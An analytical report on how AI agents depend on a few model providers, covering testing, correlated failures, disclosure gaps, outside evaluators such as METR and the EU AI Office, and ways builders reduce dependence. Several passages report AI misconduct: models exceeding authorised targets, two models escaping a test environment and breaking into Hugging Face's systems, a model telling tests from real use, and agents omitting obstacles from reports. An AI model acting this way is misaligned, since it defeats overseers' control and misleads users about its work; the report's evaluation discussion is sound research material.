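This was the largest improvement between generations that Endor Labs had recorded for Codex. But the last row hardly changed. If code has to work before it can pass as secure, that row is the share of tasks that ended with working but insecure code, so a developer who accepts any code that works would have accepted insecure code about as often as before. The scaffold also changed, because OpenAI updated Codex alongside Astra, but that update was meant to speed up computer use and probably had little effect on these results.

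### The case for a few well-tested models

Testing a model thoroughly costs about the same whether one agent uses it or 10,000 do. This favours concentration, because a provider with many customers can afford tests that no single builder could. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which is more than enough for the comparison of rare failures described above. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

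OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and behaviour in realistic work settings, and includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Outside evaluators like these have limited staff, so if they had to cover 30 equally popular model families instead of three, they could give each one only a tenth of the attention. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products in their Index. For most of the rest, tests of the underlying model are the main published evidence about safety.

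But a provider's tests of its model cannot cover combinations of tools it has never seen. OpenAI can measure how often Astra obeys a hidden instruction, but not whether a particular shop has capped its refunds or given the agent access to its payroll. Even the 54,000 Codex tasks came from OpenAI's own work, so they are a good guide to a coding agent in a software company but a much poorer one to an agent that books clinic appointments.

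Tests may also become less informative as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of distinguishing evaluations from real use, according to the system card summary quoted by Mowshowitz. He argues that test scores will become more misleading while the challenges get harder, so keeping the same score means falling behind. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, everyone who builds on it will overestimate its safety. Having more evaluators examine the same model would help only if some of them found ways around this problem.

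Shared repairs are another advantage of concentration. How many agents benefit depends largely on where the provider makes the repair.

| Where the provider makes the repair | Which agents benefit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's training | Those that move to the new version | GPT-6 Astra's stronger resistance to prompt injection |
| In filters or monitoring on the provider's service | Those that use that service | Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 |
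| In the provider's own scaffold | The provider's own agent | OpenAI's instructions in Codex |

When a provider fixes a model it hosts, the fix can reach agents very quickly because builders don't have to do anything. With an open-weight model that builders run on their own machines, each builder has to install the fix separately, and some never will. A provider can also pay for monitoring that a small builder would struggle to pay for itself. OpenAI, for example, says it now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misalignment, at significant computing cost.

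A provider's safety fixes can also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's stricter cyber safeguards could disrupt harmless users, and it lets ChatGPT and Codex users easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A builder that wants to offer its own customers this option would have to add it. Filters that protect other people may also make an agent worse at checking software for security flaws.

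### Does the provider have a reason to fix the problem?

Providers have strong reasons to fix failures that could embarrass them or hurt many customers at once. After an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

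That is a large improvement on a serious problem, and much larger than the one in the Codex simulation, where higher-severity flags fell by about half. The two tests measure different things, so some difference is unsurprising. But this pattern would also be expected if a provider worked hardest on the failures it had already noticed and knew how to measure.

A flaw that affects only one builder's unusual set of tools will probably get less attention from the model's provider. The builder may be able to fix it in the scaffold or threaten to switch providers, though concentration leaves fewer alternatives. Bazinska and colleagues hope that public comparisons of security will give providers a further incentive to improve it. The strength of that incentive depends on whether builders will choose a more secure model over one that does the work slightly better.

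Owning both the model and a popular agent also affects how a provider fixes problems. Adding an instruction to Codex is quick and cheap, while training the same behaviour into a model takes longer and could make the model worse in other ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a layered strategy that includes alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. But when a provider fixes a problem in its own scaffold, customers who run their own agents have to wait for the next model or find their own solution.

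### Many small failures or one large one

Concentration can reduce the average amount of harm while making a widespread failure more likely. Suppose 100 agents all use one well-tested model, which has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose another 100 are spread evenly over ten less thoroughly tested models, each with an independent 10 percent chance of such a flaw. On average, 2 agents in the first group and 10 in the second would have a flawed model, but the chance that all 100 would have one is 2 percent in the first group and one in ten billion in the second.

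| | One well-tested model | Ten less-tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flawed agents | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that more than half are flawed | 2% | About 0.015% |

The single model is five times safer on average, but the chance that most of the agents have a flaw at once is more than 100 times higher. The average matters for agents that draft marketing emails, but when agents approve payments at many banks, failures at all of them on the same day could do far more harm than the same number spread over several years.

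The example exaggerates the protection that ten models would give, because different models tend to share some weaknesses and some attacks work on more than one model. It also depends on a popular model being better tested, which seems likely for the three big families but doesn't follow from popularity alone.

The harm from a flaw also depends on how long it lasts. If a provider takes two days to repair a flaw in all 100 agents, the total exposure is 200 agent-days. If ten agents have a flaw that nobody notices for a year, the total is 3,650. More people look for flaws in a widely used model, and its provider can often repair them for everyone, so visible failures may well be shorter. This advantage is smaller for failures that are hard to notice, such as an agent not mentioning an obstacle it met, because many users will read that the work is finished and have no reason to complain.

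## Can outsiders examine the agents and the models beneath them?

If users don't notice a flaw in an agent, researchers, customers' security teams and regulators can look for it only if companies publish what they know or let outsiders test their products. Most companies that sell agents publish little about safety.

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents in their Index: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party tests, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents (University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*). They found no public information for 135 of these 240 fields, or 56 percent. Only about 8 percent of the Index's other 1,110 fields were blank.

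For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by anyone else. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four belong to companies that also make the underlying model. The same is true of Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, the only three products with documented third-party testing.

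For business agents, 66 percent of the safety fields were blank, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Moonshot AI and Manus had each published information for one field.

A company with a blank field may still have tested its agent. HubSpot, for instance, had a security firm try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results. Large customers can often see such reports under a confidentiality agreement, so they may know more than the public. Companies could also have filled some of the gaps when the researchers sent them draft entries, but few responded in detail. Developers were not especially open about performance either, since only nine agents came with results from capability benchmarks.

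### Who can see what

Suppose a clinic's booking agent cancels the wrong patient's appointment. An investigator would want to know which model version requested the cancellation, what instructions the builder had written, what permissions the clinic had set and what the booking system sent back. If the agent runs on a closed model, no single party has all of this information.

| | The model's weights and training | The builder's scaffold | The clinic's settings and records |
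|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes | Only what arrives in requests | Only what arrives in requests |
| Agent builder | No | Yes | Some, depending on the contract |
| Clinic | No | Very little | Yes |
| Outside researcher | No | Only if the builder publishes it | No |

The provider can see some of what an agent is doing, because every request contains the builder's instructions and a description of the tools. But it handles too many requests to read them all, its privacy terms may restrict what it can look at, and a request to cancel an appointment doesn't show that the patient needed the appointment. The builder sees more of the context but cannot examine the model's internals to find out why it picked the wrong name.

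An outsider who relies on the model's system card can therefore be badly misled about the agent. Leon Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that system cards may give regulators and buyers false assurance. For example, a model may have done very well in tests where it had to ask before cancelling anything, but those results give a clinic little assurance if the agent's builder has turned off that confirmation step.

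Websites that agents visit are outsiders too, and many cannot tell which agent they are dealing with. Six of the 30 agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish stable details that a website can use to recognise them. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify that they came from it. If another agent bought all the tickets to a concert, the seller might be unable to prove which company's product had done it.

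### What researchers can learn through an API

Anyone with an account and some money can test a closed model through its API. Researchers can send it thousands of prompts, count its mistakes and compare it with rival models. Much of the evidence on correlated errors and prompt injection came from tests of this kind. Researchers need only ordinary service from the provider, so the provider has no say in what they publish.

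API tests are much better at showing what a model does than why. Kim and colleagues could not explain why a Google model and a Writer model made such similar mistakes. Someone with both models' weights and training records probably could have. Spiro likewise had to guess which answers to the forecasting questions the models had already seen.

Researchers also may not know exactly what they are testing. Suppose that in March a researcher sends a model 500 emails containing hidden instructions, and the model follows the instructions in 20 of them. In June it follows them in 40 out of another 500. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1 percent of the time, so something has probably changed. But the change could be in the model, a filter in front of it, or a setting such as how long the model reasons before answering.

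Providers often sell dated versions of a model that are supposed to stay the same, which helps, but the software around the model can still change. For instance, Fable 5's new classifier diverts some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so a careless researcher could report Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Testing a finished agent is even harder because outsiders may not know which model it uses.

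Once a provider retires a model, outsiders cannot repeat earlier tests of it. If two studies of the original GPT-5 disagree, for example, researchers will soon have to rely on the prompts and answers they saved. Running the same prompts on a newer model won't show which study was right. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

### Terms of service and account bans

Providers generally forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards. A researcher testing a jailbreak looks much like an attacker, so a provider may suspend the account before finding out who is using it. Around the end of 2023, the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its model would produce near-copies of scenes from films.

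Banning a researcher's account does more damage when there are few providers. A researcher who loses access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can no longer directly test the models beneath almost every big agent sold outside China. Even the risk of a ban gives people whose work depends on those accounts a reason to choose topics less likely to get them banned.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed legal and technical "safe harbours" to protect good-faith research. A company offering the legal safe harbour would promise not to sue people who tested its models responsibly and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour would also commit the company not to suspend their accounts. A company might use its control over who qualifies to keep critics out, so the researchers suggested letting universities or other independent bodies help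 decide, or giving people a proper way to appeal.

That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour by AI models. It concluded that the main obstacles came from companies' terms and account controls rather than from the law against breaking digital locks. The exemptions from that round run until October 2027, so researchers still had no such exemption in 2026. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. It commits only the companies that adopt it to treat good-faith testing as authorised.

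Eighteen of the 30 agents in the Index have a bug bounty or a formal way to report vulnerabilities. These programmes are useful for finding security holes, such as a flaw that lets a web page hijack a browser agent, but they are often a poor fit for other problems. If an agent doesn't report that a file was missing, for example, it hasn't let an attacker in, so a company might reasonably reject the finding as outside its programme.

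### Are providers becoming more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main model, from the sources of its training data to how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average then fell to 40. IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

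Part of the drop may be due to the researchers changing the questions in 2025 and scoring some companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. The rise in 2024 was also partly due to a change of method. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and many disclosed new information in them. In 2025 some important companies, including Anthropic, submitted nothing, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

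Comparing the same companies over time removes part of the problem. Among the three providers that matter most to agents, OpenAI lost 14 points between 2024 and 2025, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, an average of about 8. Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. The three main providers therefore seem to have become somewhat less open, or at least to have done worse on the new questions, but they did not cause most of the decline. One of the researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

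Companies were most secretive about training data, computing, how people use their models and the economic effects of that use. They published more about safety tests, but often left out the details another team would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A builder comparing two models' published scores therefore cannot tell how much of the difference comes from one model having been trained on more of the test questions.

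A developer that publishes a model's weights isn't necessarily open about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. Yet the companies whose models power most agents were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

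### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Some outsiders get much more access than an API provides. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

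METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Faster improvement probably gives agent builders more new versions to test.

Outsiders could not have made this estimate in the same way from public releases. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic never released, and the dates when most employees could start using them. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor while the public still has its predecessor.

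METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

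Access to the private report also affected METR's verdict on safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about an earlier report. It found that the section on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the staff survey Anthropic cited was small and its questions were too coarse.

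METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's conclusions to the public but discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and was free to reveal whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. Brinsa reports that METR conceded readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

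Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The second reason is better than most companies have for secrecy, because a faster race among AI developers could be dangerous. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and readers cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary without seeing what it covered.

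METR's published criticism suggests that it has not gone easy on Anthropic so far, though it might be tempted to because it depends on companies for access and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. The assessment's narrow scope is a larger limitation. It was about the speed of research at Anthropic, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a clinic's agent running on Claude is safe.

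Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

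Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR has similar daily access, but it is there by invitation and lacks the examiners' legal powers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Results that depend on privileged access are hard to repeat, because another team cannot check them unless Anthropic lets it in too.

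### What the European Commission can inspect

The European Commission can examine AI models without an invitation from their providers. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for what the Act calls general-purpose models, which are mostly foundation models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

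The Commission's AI Office will normally start by asking for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, it can evaluate the model through an API or with deeper access that can include source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a request is much milder than an evaluation because the provider is still describing its own model.

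These powers target models and apply unevenly to agents. The Act treats an agent as an AI system, a separate category with its own rules. The AI Office can supervise a system directly if the same company developed both the system and its underlying model, which would cover an agent like ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's Breeze, however, runs on OpenAI's model, so the Commission could examine the model but would generally have to leave Breeze to national authorities.

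Those authorities are less prepared. By March 2026, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The strictest rules for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. Most agents that answer customers or tidy up records will probably never count as high-risk, but they must still tell people that they are dealing with an AI. That rule also took effect on August 2, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). At the end of 2025, 21 of the agents in the Index had no documented practice of telling people this by default.

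Builders can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel if a provider's technical documents fall short of what the Act requires, but they may not want to report the company that supplies their model. Whistleblowers also have a confidential channel.

Before August, the EU could be as dependent on company announcements as anyone else. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Commission can now demand more information, but the Act also requires it to protect trade secrets, so the public may still learn only the outcome.

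### Are a few models easier to examine?

Concentration makes part of an evaluator's job easier because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, evaluators can focus on the risks of only a handful of models. Suppose an evaluator has 300 working days a year to cover 100 agents that run on three models. That allows three days per agent, or 100 days per model if the evaluator studies the models instead. When an attack works on one model, the evaluator also has a good idea of what to try on every agent that uses it.

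The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's study of Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks. If the whole unit did nothing else, it could complete about 60 studies of that size in a year. That could reasonably cover three large providers, even if they cooperated less than Anthropic did, but only a small fraction of the thousands of agents, each with its own tools and permissions.

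With few models, there are also few people who know them well. According to its website, METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Its experience with one organization surely improves its work with the next. But if METR's methods miss a certain kind of failure, several companies and a regulator could all miss it. Independent researchers with ordinary API accounts are a useful check on this, which makes losing them to bans more harmful.

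Providers have some good reasons for limiting what outsiders see. Anthropic argues that parts of its safety work could help malicious users, and that information about computing and training is commercially sensitive. Publishing a working jailbreak would endanger every agent built on the model until the provider fixed the flaw, and the provider has no right to give away customers' conversations. These are much stronger arguments against publication than against confidential inspection, since METR or the Commission can study a jailbreak without publishing it.

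The same reasons are a weaker explanation for the gaps in what builders publish. A description of when an agent asks for approval, or which model it used on a given date, would help an attacker little and a competitor probably even less. Some builders may not have run the tests that a system card would describe, and good tests cost money. But a customer deciding whether to let an agent cancel appointments would also want to know if those tests had not been run.

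## What would reduce the dependence, and at what cost?

A clinic that worries about its booking agent could pay for a second model, run one on its own machines or ask for a better contract. Each option protects against only some failures, so a clinic that buys protection against outages may be no safer from a government order. The cheapest first step is to find out which suppliers its agents already share.

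### Finding the shared suppliers

*The AI Resilience Challenge* (Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, November 23, 2026) warns that buying from several AI suppliers may protect a company less than it expects. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that separate products can run on the same model or in the same cloud. Even products with no supplier in common can share blind spots.

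Cueto (2026) reports in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the university's researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September, 36 of them Zurich executives. Their report therefore largely reflects the worries of one insurance company's managers. It identifies exposures but doesn't measure how often such failures happen or how much they cost. Its framework is purely conceptual and gives no failure probabilities, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026).

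The framework sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. If a shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, the loss is small and the cause is obvious. An outage at a model provider also has an identifiable cause, but it affects many companies at once. The other two zones cover errors that are hard to explain or attribute to anyone, and systemic failures whose causes and scale are almost impossible to predict.

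Insurers have a particular reason to care about shared suppliers, because one supplier's failure can cause many claims at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year, can expect to pay about $10 million. If the losses are independent, its chance of paying more than $20 million is well below 1 percent. If they all come from one flaw in one model, it has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion.

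Zurich suggests that rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions could be early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. By that test, insurers showed little alarm in August, when QBE, Beazley and others were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies applied to AI, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites.

The report's main practical advice is to map dependencies beyond direct suppliers. Suppose a hotel buys three agents from three companies, to answer guests, book repairs and pay invoices. If it asks enough questions, it may learn that two run on Claude through Amazon's cloud and the third runs on GPT with Claude as its backup. An order withdrawing Claude would stop two agents and leave the third without a backup.

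Mapping mostly takes staff time, but it depends on sellers answering the questions. The AI Agent Index could not establish which model Perplexity's Comet used, and a hotel may not be able to find out either. Even financial companies, which have more experience of this than most, know their suppliers' AI much less well than their own. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77 percent for systems they had developed themselves. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), which reports these figures, adds that 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead.

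### A tested backup model

A backup is a second model that the builder has already fitted to its agent. In the earlier example, a backup reduced the time without any model from 44 hours a year to 4.6. This assumes that the agent works on the second model. If nobody has adjusted the prompts or checked the tool calls for that model, the builder may discover during an outage that the agent doesn't work on it.

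Testing a backup takes less work than testing a permanent replacement, because customers will usually put up with a slightly worse agent for a few hours. The full comparison described earlier took 150 hours of grading per model. Suppose the builder only needs to know that the backup completes more than 80 percent of its tasks, and it really completes 87 percent. A test of about 180 tasks would have an 80 percent chance of establishing that the backup exceeds the threshold, and grading them would take 15 hours. Repeating the test for 12 new versions a year would take 180 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work.

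Tests can still miss an expired password or a usage limit. Providers often base limits on a customer's past spending, so a builder that has spent almost nothing with its backup provider may not be able to move all of its traffic there at once. One precaution is to send the backup 5 percent of real work all the time. If the backup's completion rate is three percentage points lower, the overall rate falls by only 0.15 points, or 15 extra failures per 10,000 tasks.

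How much a backup helps against a government order depends on where it comes from. An older Claude model was good enough when Fable 5 became unavailable, but a defence contractor barred from using Claude needed another company's model. A German developer worried about US government orders would need a model that doesn't rely on an American company to keep it running.

St. Gallen advice reported by Netzwoche says companies should also test whether they can override an AI's decisions and keep critical work going without AI. For the clinic, this could mean a receptionist with a phone and a recent copy of the appointments. The receptionist would handle fewer bookings than the agent, and the clinic would save less money because it would have to keep paying someone who knew how to do the job. But no model failure can disable this backup, and a receptionist is unlikely to share a model's blind spots.

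### Routing work among several providers

Some companies use all their suppliers continuously instead of keeping one in reserve. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that Form3, a British payments company, runs its services across several cloud providers at once. An agent builder can do something similar with a router, software that chooses a model for each task according to price, speed or difficulty.

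A builder that already sends work to three providers can much more credibly threaten to leave any one of them. Routing also limits how much work a single bad update can affect. If a new version of one model starts leaving out obstacles, and that model does a third of the work, the other two-thirds is unaffected. However, the builder must test three models, and the chance that at least one of them has a flaw at any given time is greater.

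Changing models partway through a task can be expensive. Providers often give a large discount on text they have recently processed, which matters to agents because every call repeats most of the previous one. Suppose a task has built up 40,000 tokens of history, the normal price is $5 per million tokens, and repeated text costs a tenth as much. Sending that history with the next call costs 2 cents if the agent stays with its provider and 20 cents if it switches. The old model's reasoning may also be unavailable to the new one, since some providers hide or encrypt it. It is usually better to pick a provider at the start of a task and switch only if that provider fails.

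A router can also become a single point of failure. One that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, about twice as long as the two providers in the example were down at the same time. A builder that uses another company's router needs a way to bypass it when it fails. That company may also see every request, which some customers won't accept.

Messer, a company founder with an interest in the question, uses "choke point" to mean any place where one party decides what a business pays, what it can use and how fast it can move. An outside router could easily become one. His advice to rent the model but own the harness is sensible here, because a builder that keeps its instructions, tests and stored notes in its own systems has less to rebuild when it changes the router or the model.

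### Running an open-weight model in-house

A builder that downloads an open-weight model removes more kinds of dependence than any contract could. The developer can't cut off access, raise the price, retire the version or change its behaviour. But the builder becomes responsible for keeping the model running, and may not do it as reliably as a large provider.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. In Taboga's comparison, a Z.ai model was about five points behind the leader on a composite benchmark in mid-2026. How much this gap matters depends on the work. The best open-weight models are probably better than the closed models many agents used at the start of the year, so an agent that tidied customer records well in January could probably do so now with an open-weight model. A company trying to sell the most capable coding agent would lose more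 by switching, because its rivals could still use the best closed models.

The cost of hardware makes running a model in-house a poor choice for many small builders. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used as the base for Composer 2, has about a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight AI chips of 141 gigabytes each has enough memory to hold the parameters and work on many tasks at once. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $210,000 a year, and a backup server doubles that to $420,000.

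| What the builder would otherwise pay | Tasks a year needed to justify $420,000 of hardware |
|---|---|
| $1 per task for a closed model | 420,000 |
| $0.10 per task for the same open-weight model from a hosting company | 4.2 million |

These hypothetical figures leave out the engineers who maintain the servers, and two servers might not be enough for 4.2 million tasks. Based on these figures, most builders should probably rent open-weight models from a hosting company. Renting keeps much of the independence, because several hosts can offer the same weights and a builder can switch hosts without changing models. The builder should still run a short test after switching, because hosts sometimes compress a model or run it with different settings.

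A model running in-house also lacks the filters and monitoring a provider runs on its own service, so the builder has to learn about new attacks and block them alone. Someone with the weights can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that open-weight models create "new concerns of different uncontrolled harms", and listed safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the UK's approach. Nobody can recall published weights, which attracts builders afraid of losing their model but also makes the weights dangerous in the wrong hands.

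### How independent are the Chinese models?

A German company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can keep its data out of China, and the Chinese government cannot switch the model off. But the company still relies on Chinese developers to publish the next version. If they decided to keep their best models closed, or their government told them to, the company's agent would keep working but would gradually fall behind. The company's customers, or its own government, might also forbid Chinese models. The company can test the model for political bias fairly easily, but a hidden flaw triggered only by a rare phrase would be very hard to find.

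American alternatives exist, such as gpt-oss-120b, the model ServiceNow uses. OpenAI can no longer take it away from companies that have downloaded it. But a model more than a year old is better suited to simple tasks, such as sorting emails, than to long ones.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also raises doubts about independence. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though it can break a provider's terms. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

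People disagree about how much the Chinese developers owe to distillation. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. The official's view supports a policy Washington wants to pursue, and people close to the developers have reasons to play distillation down.

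Whether an open model was distilled from Claude hardly matters to a builder that wants a backup for outages, because the model keeps running when Claude fails. It matters more to a builder that wants a second model to check Claude's work, because a model trained on Claude's answers may have learned some of Claude's mistakes. Distillation also affects how well open-weight models will keep up with closed ones. If the US official is right and American providers find a way to prevent it, the gap could widen again, and a builder that had counted on good free models would have to return to those providers.

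### Training a model of one's own

A builder can go further and train a model for its own product, as Cursor did. Starting from an open-weight model avoids most of the cost, but the training still takes specialists, chips and good examples of the agent's work that the builder is allowed to use. Training from scratch costs far more. Cursor got the chips to do this by selling itself to SpaceX, and then lost access to OpenAI's models because of its new owner.

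A company that trains its own model may also take on a provider's legal duties. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of the new one if the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original. Cursor seems to be well over that limit, since it said Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2.

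Small specialised models are a cheaper option. Messer imagines companies running 30 or 50 of them. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls per task, and the builder moves the 12 easiest to small models of its own. This makes the builder less exposed to price rises and might cut its bill considerably, but the agent still can't finish a task if the provider of the other eight calls has an outage.

Fine-tuning a provider's closed model gives no independence, because the tuned model usually stays on the provider's service. OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning of its closed models.

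### Asking for better terms

A contract is the main protection against a provider's own decisions, and it costs little if the builder has enough bargaining power. Useful clauses include:

- a minimum notice period before the provider stops supplying the builder, even if the builder changes owners
- a date until which the provider will keep a particular version running
- access to the next version before the old one disappears
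- a copy of the agent's logs and stored memory in a format that another model can use

OpenAI normally gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, which is already long enough for most builders to test a replacement. One employee could do 150 hours of grading in about four weeks, leaving about five months to fix problems. Builders are more exposed when a provider stops supplying a particular customer. Cursor had 76 days between OpenAI's announcement and the cut-off, and Windsurf had much less time.

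Keeping an old version available for longer isn't always good for customers, because it keeps its weaknesses and its replacement may resist prompt injection much better. If both versions are available for a few months, builders have time to test the new one without staying on the weaker one for years.

Contracts are much less useful in an outage. Suppose a provider credits a shop 10 percent of its $20,000 monthly bill, or $2,000. If the outage left 2,000 returns half finished, and staff paid $30 an hour need five minutes to check each one, the checking alone costs $5,000. Insurance could cover some of the difference, but Zurich itself cautions that insurance cannot replace reducing the risk or absorb every systemic loss. Nor can a contract oblige a provider to break the law, as Legion LegalTech discovered.

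Small builders mostly have to accept standard terms. Large customers can bargain for better ones, such as longer notice of changes, perhaps by committing to spend a minimum amount over several years. But that commitment also makes it more expensive to leave.

### What financial regulators cover

Financial regulators in Europe already supervise some technology companies because so many banks depend on them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, requires financial companies to keep registers of their technology contracts. The registers let regulators map dependence across the whole industry, which no single bank could do, and give them a starting point for deciding which suppliers are critical. Regulators can then examine those suppliers' governance, risk management and resilience, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft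 and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

By July 2026 the EU had designated 19 critical suppliers, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. They include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

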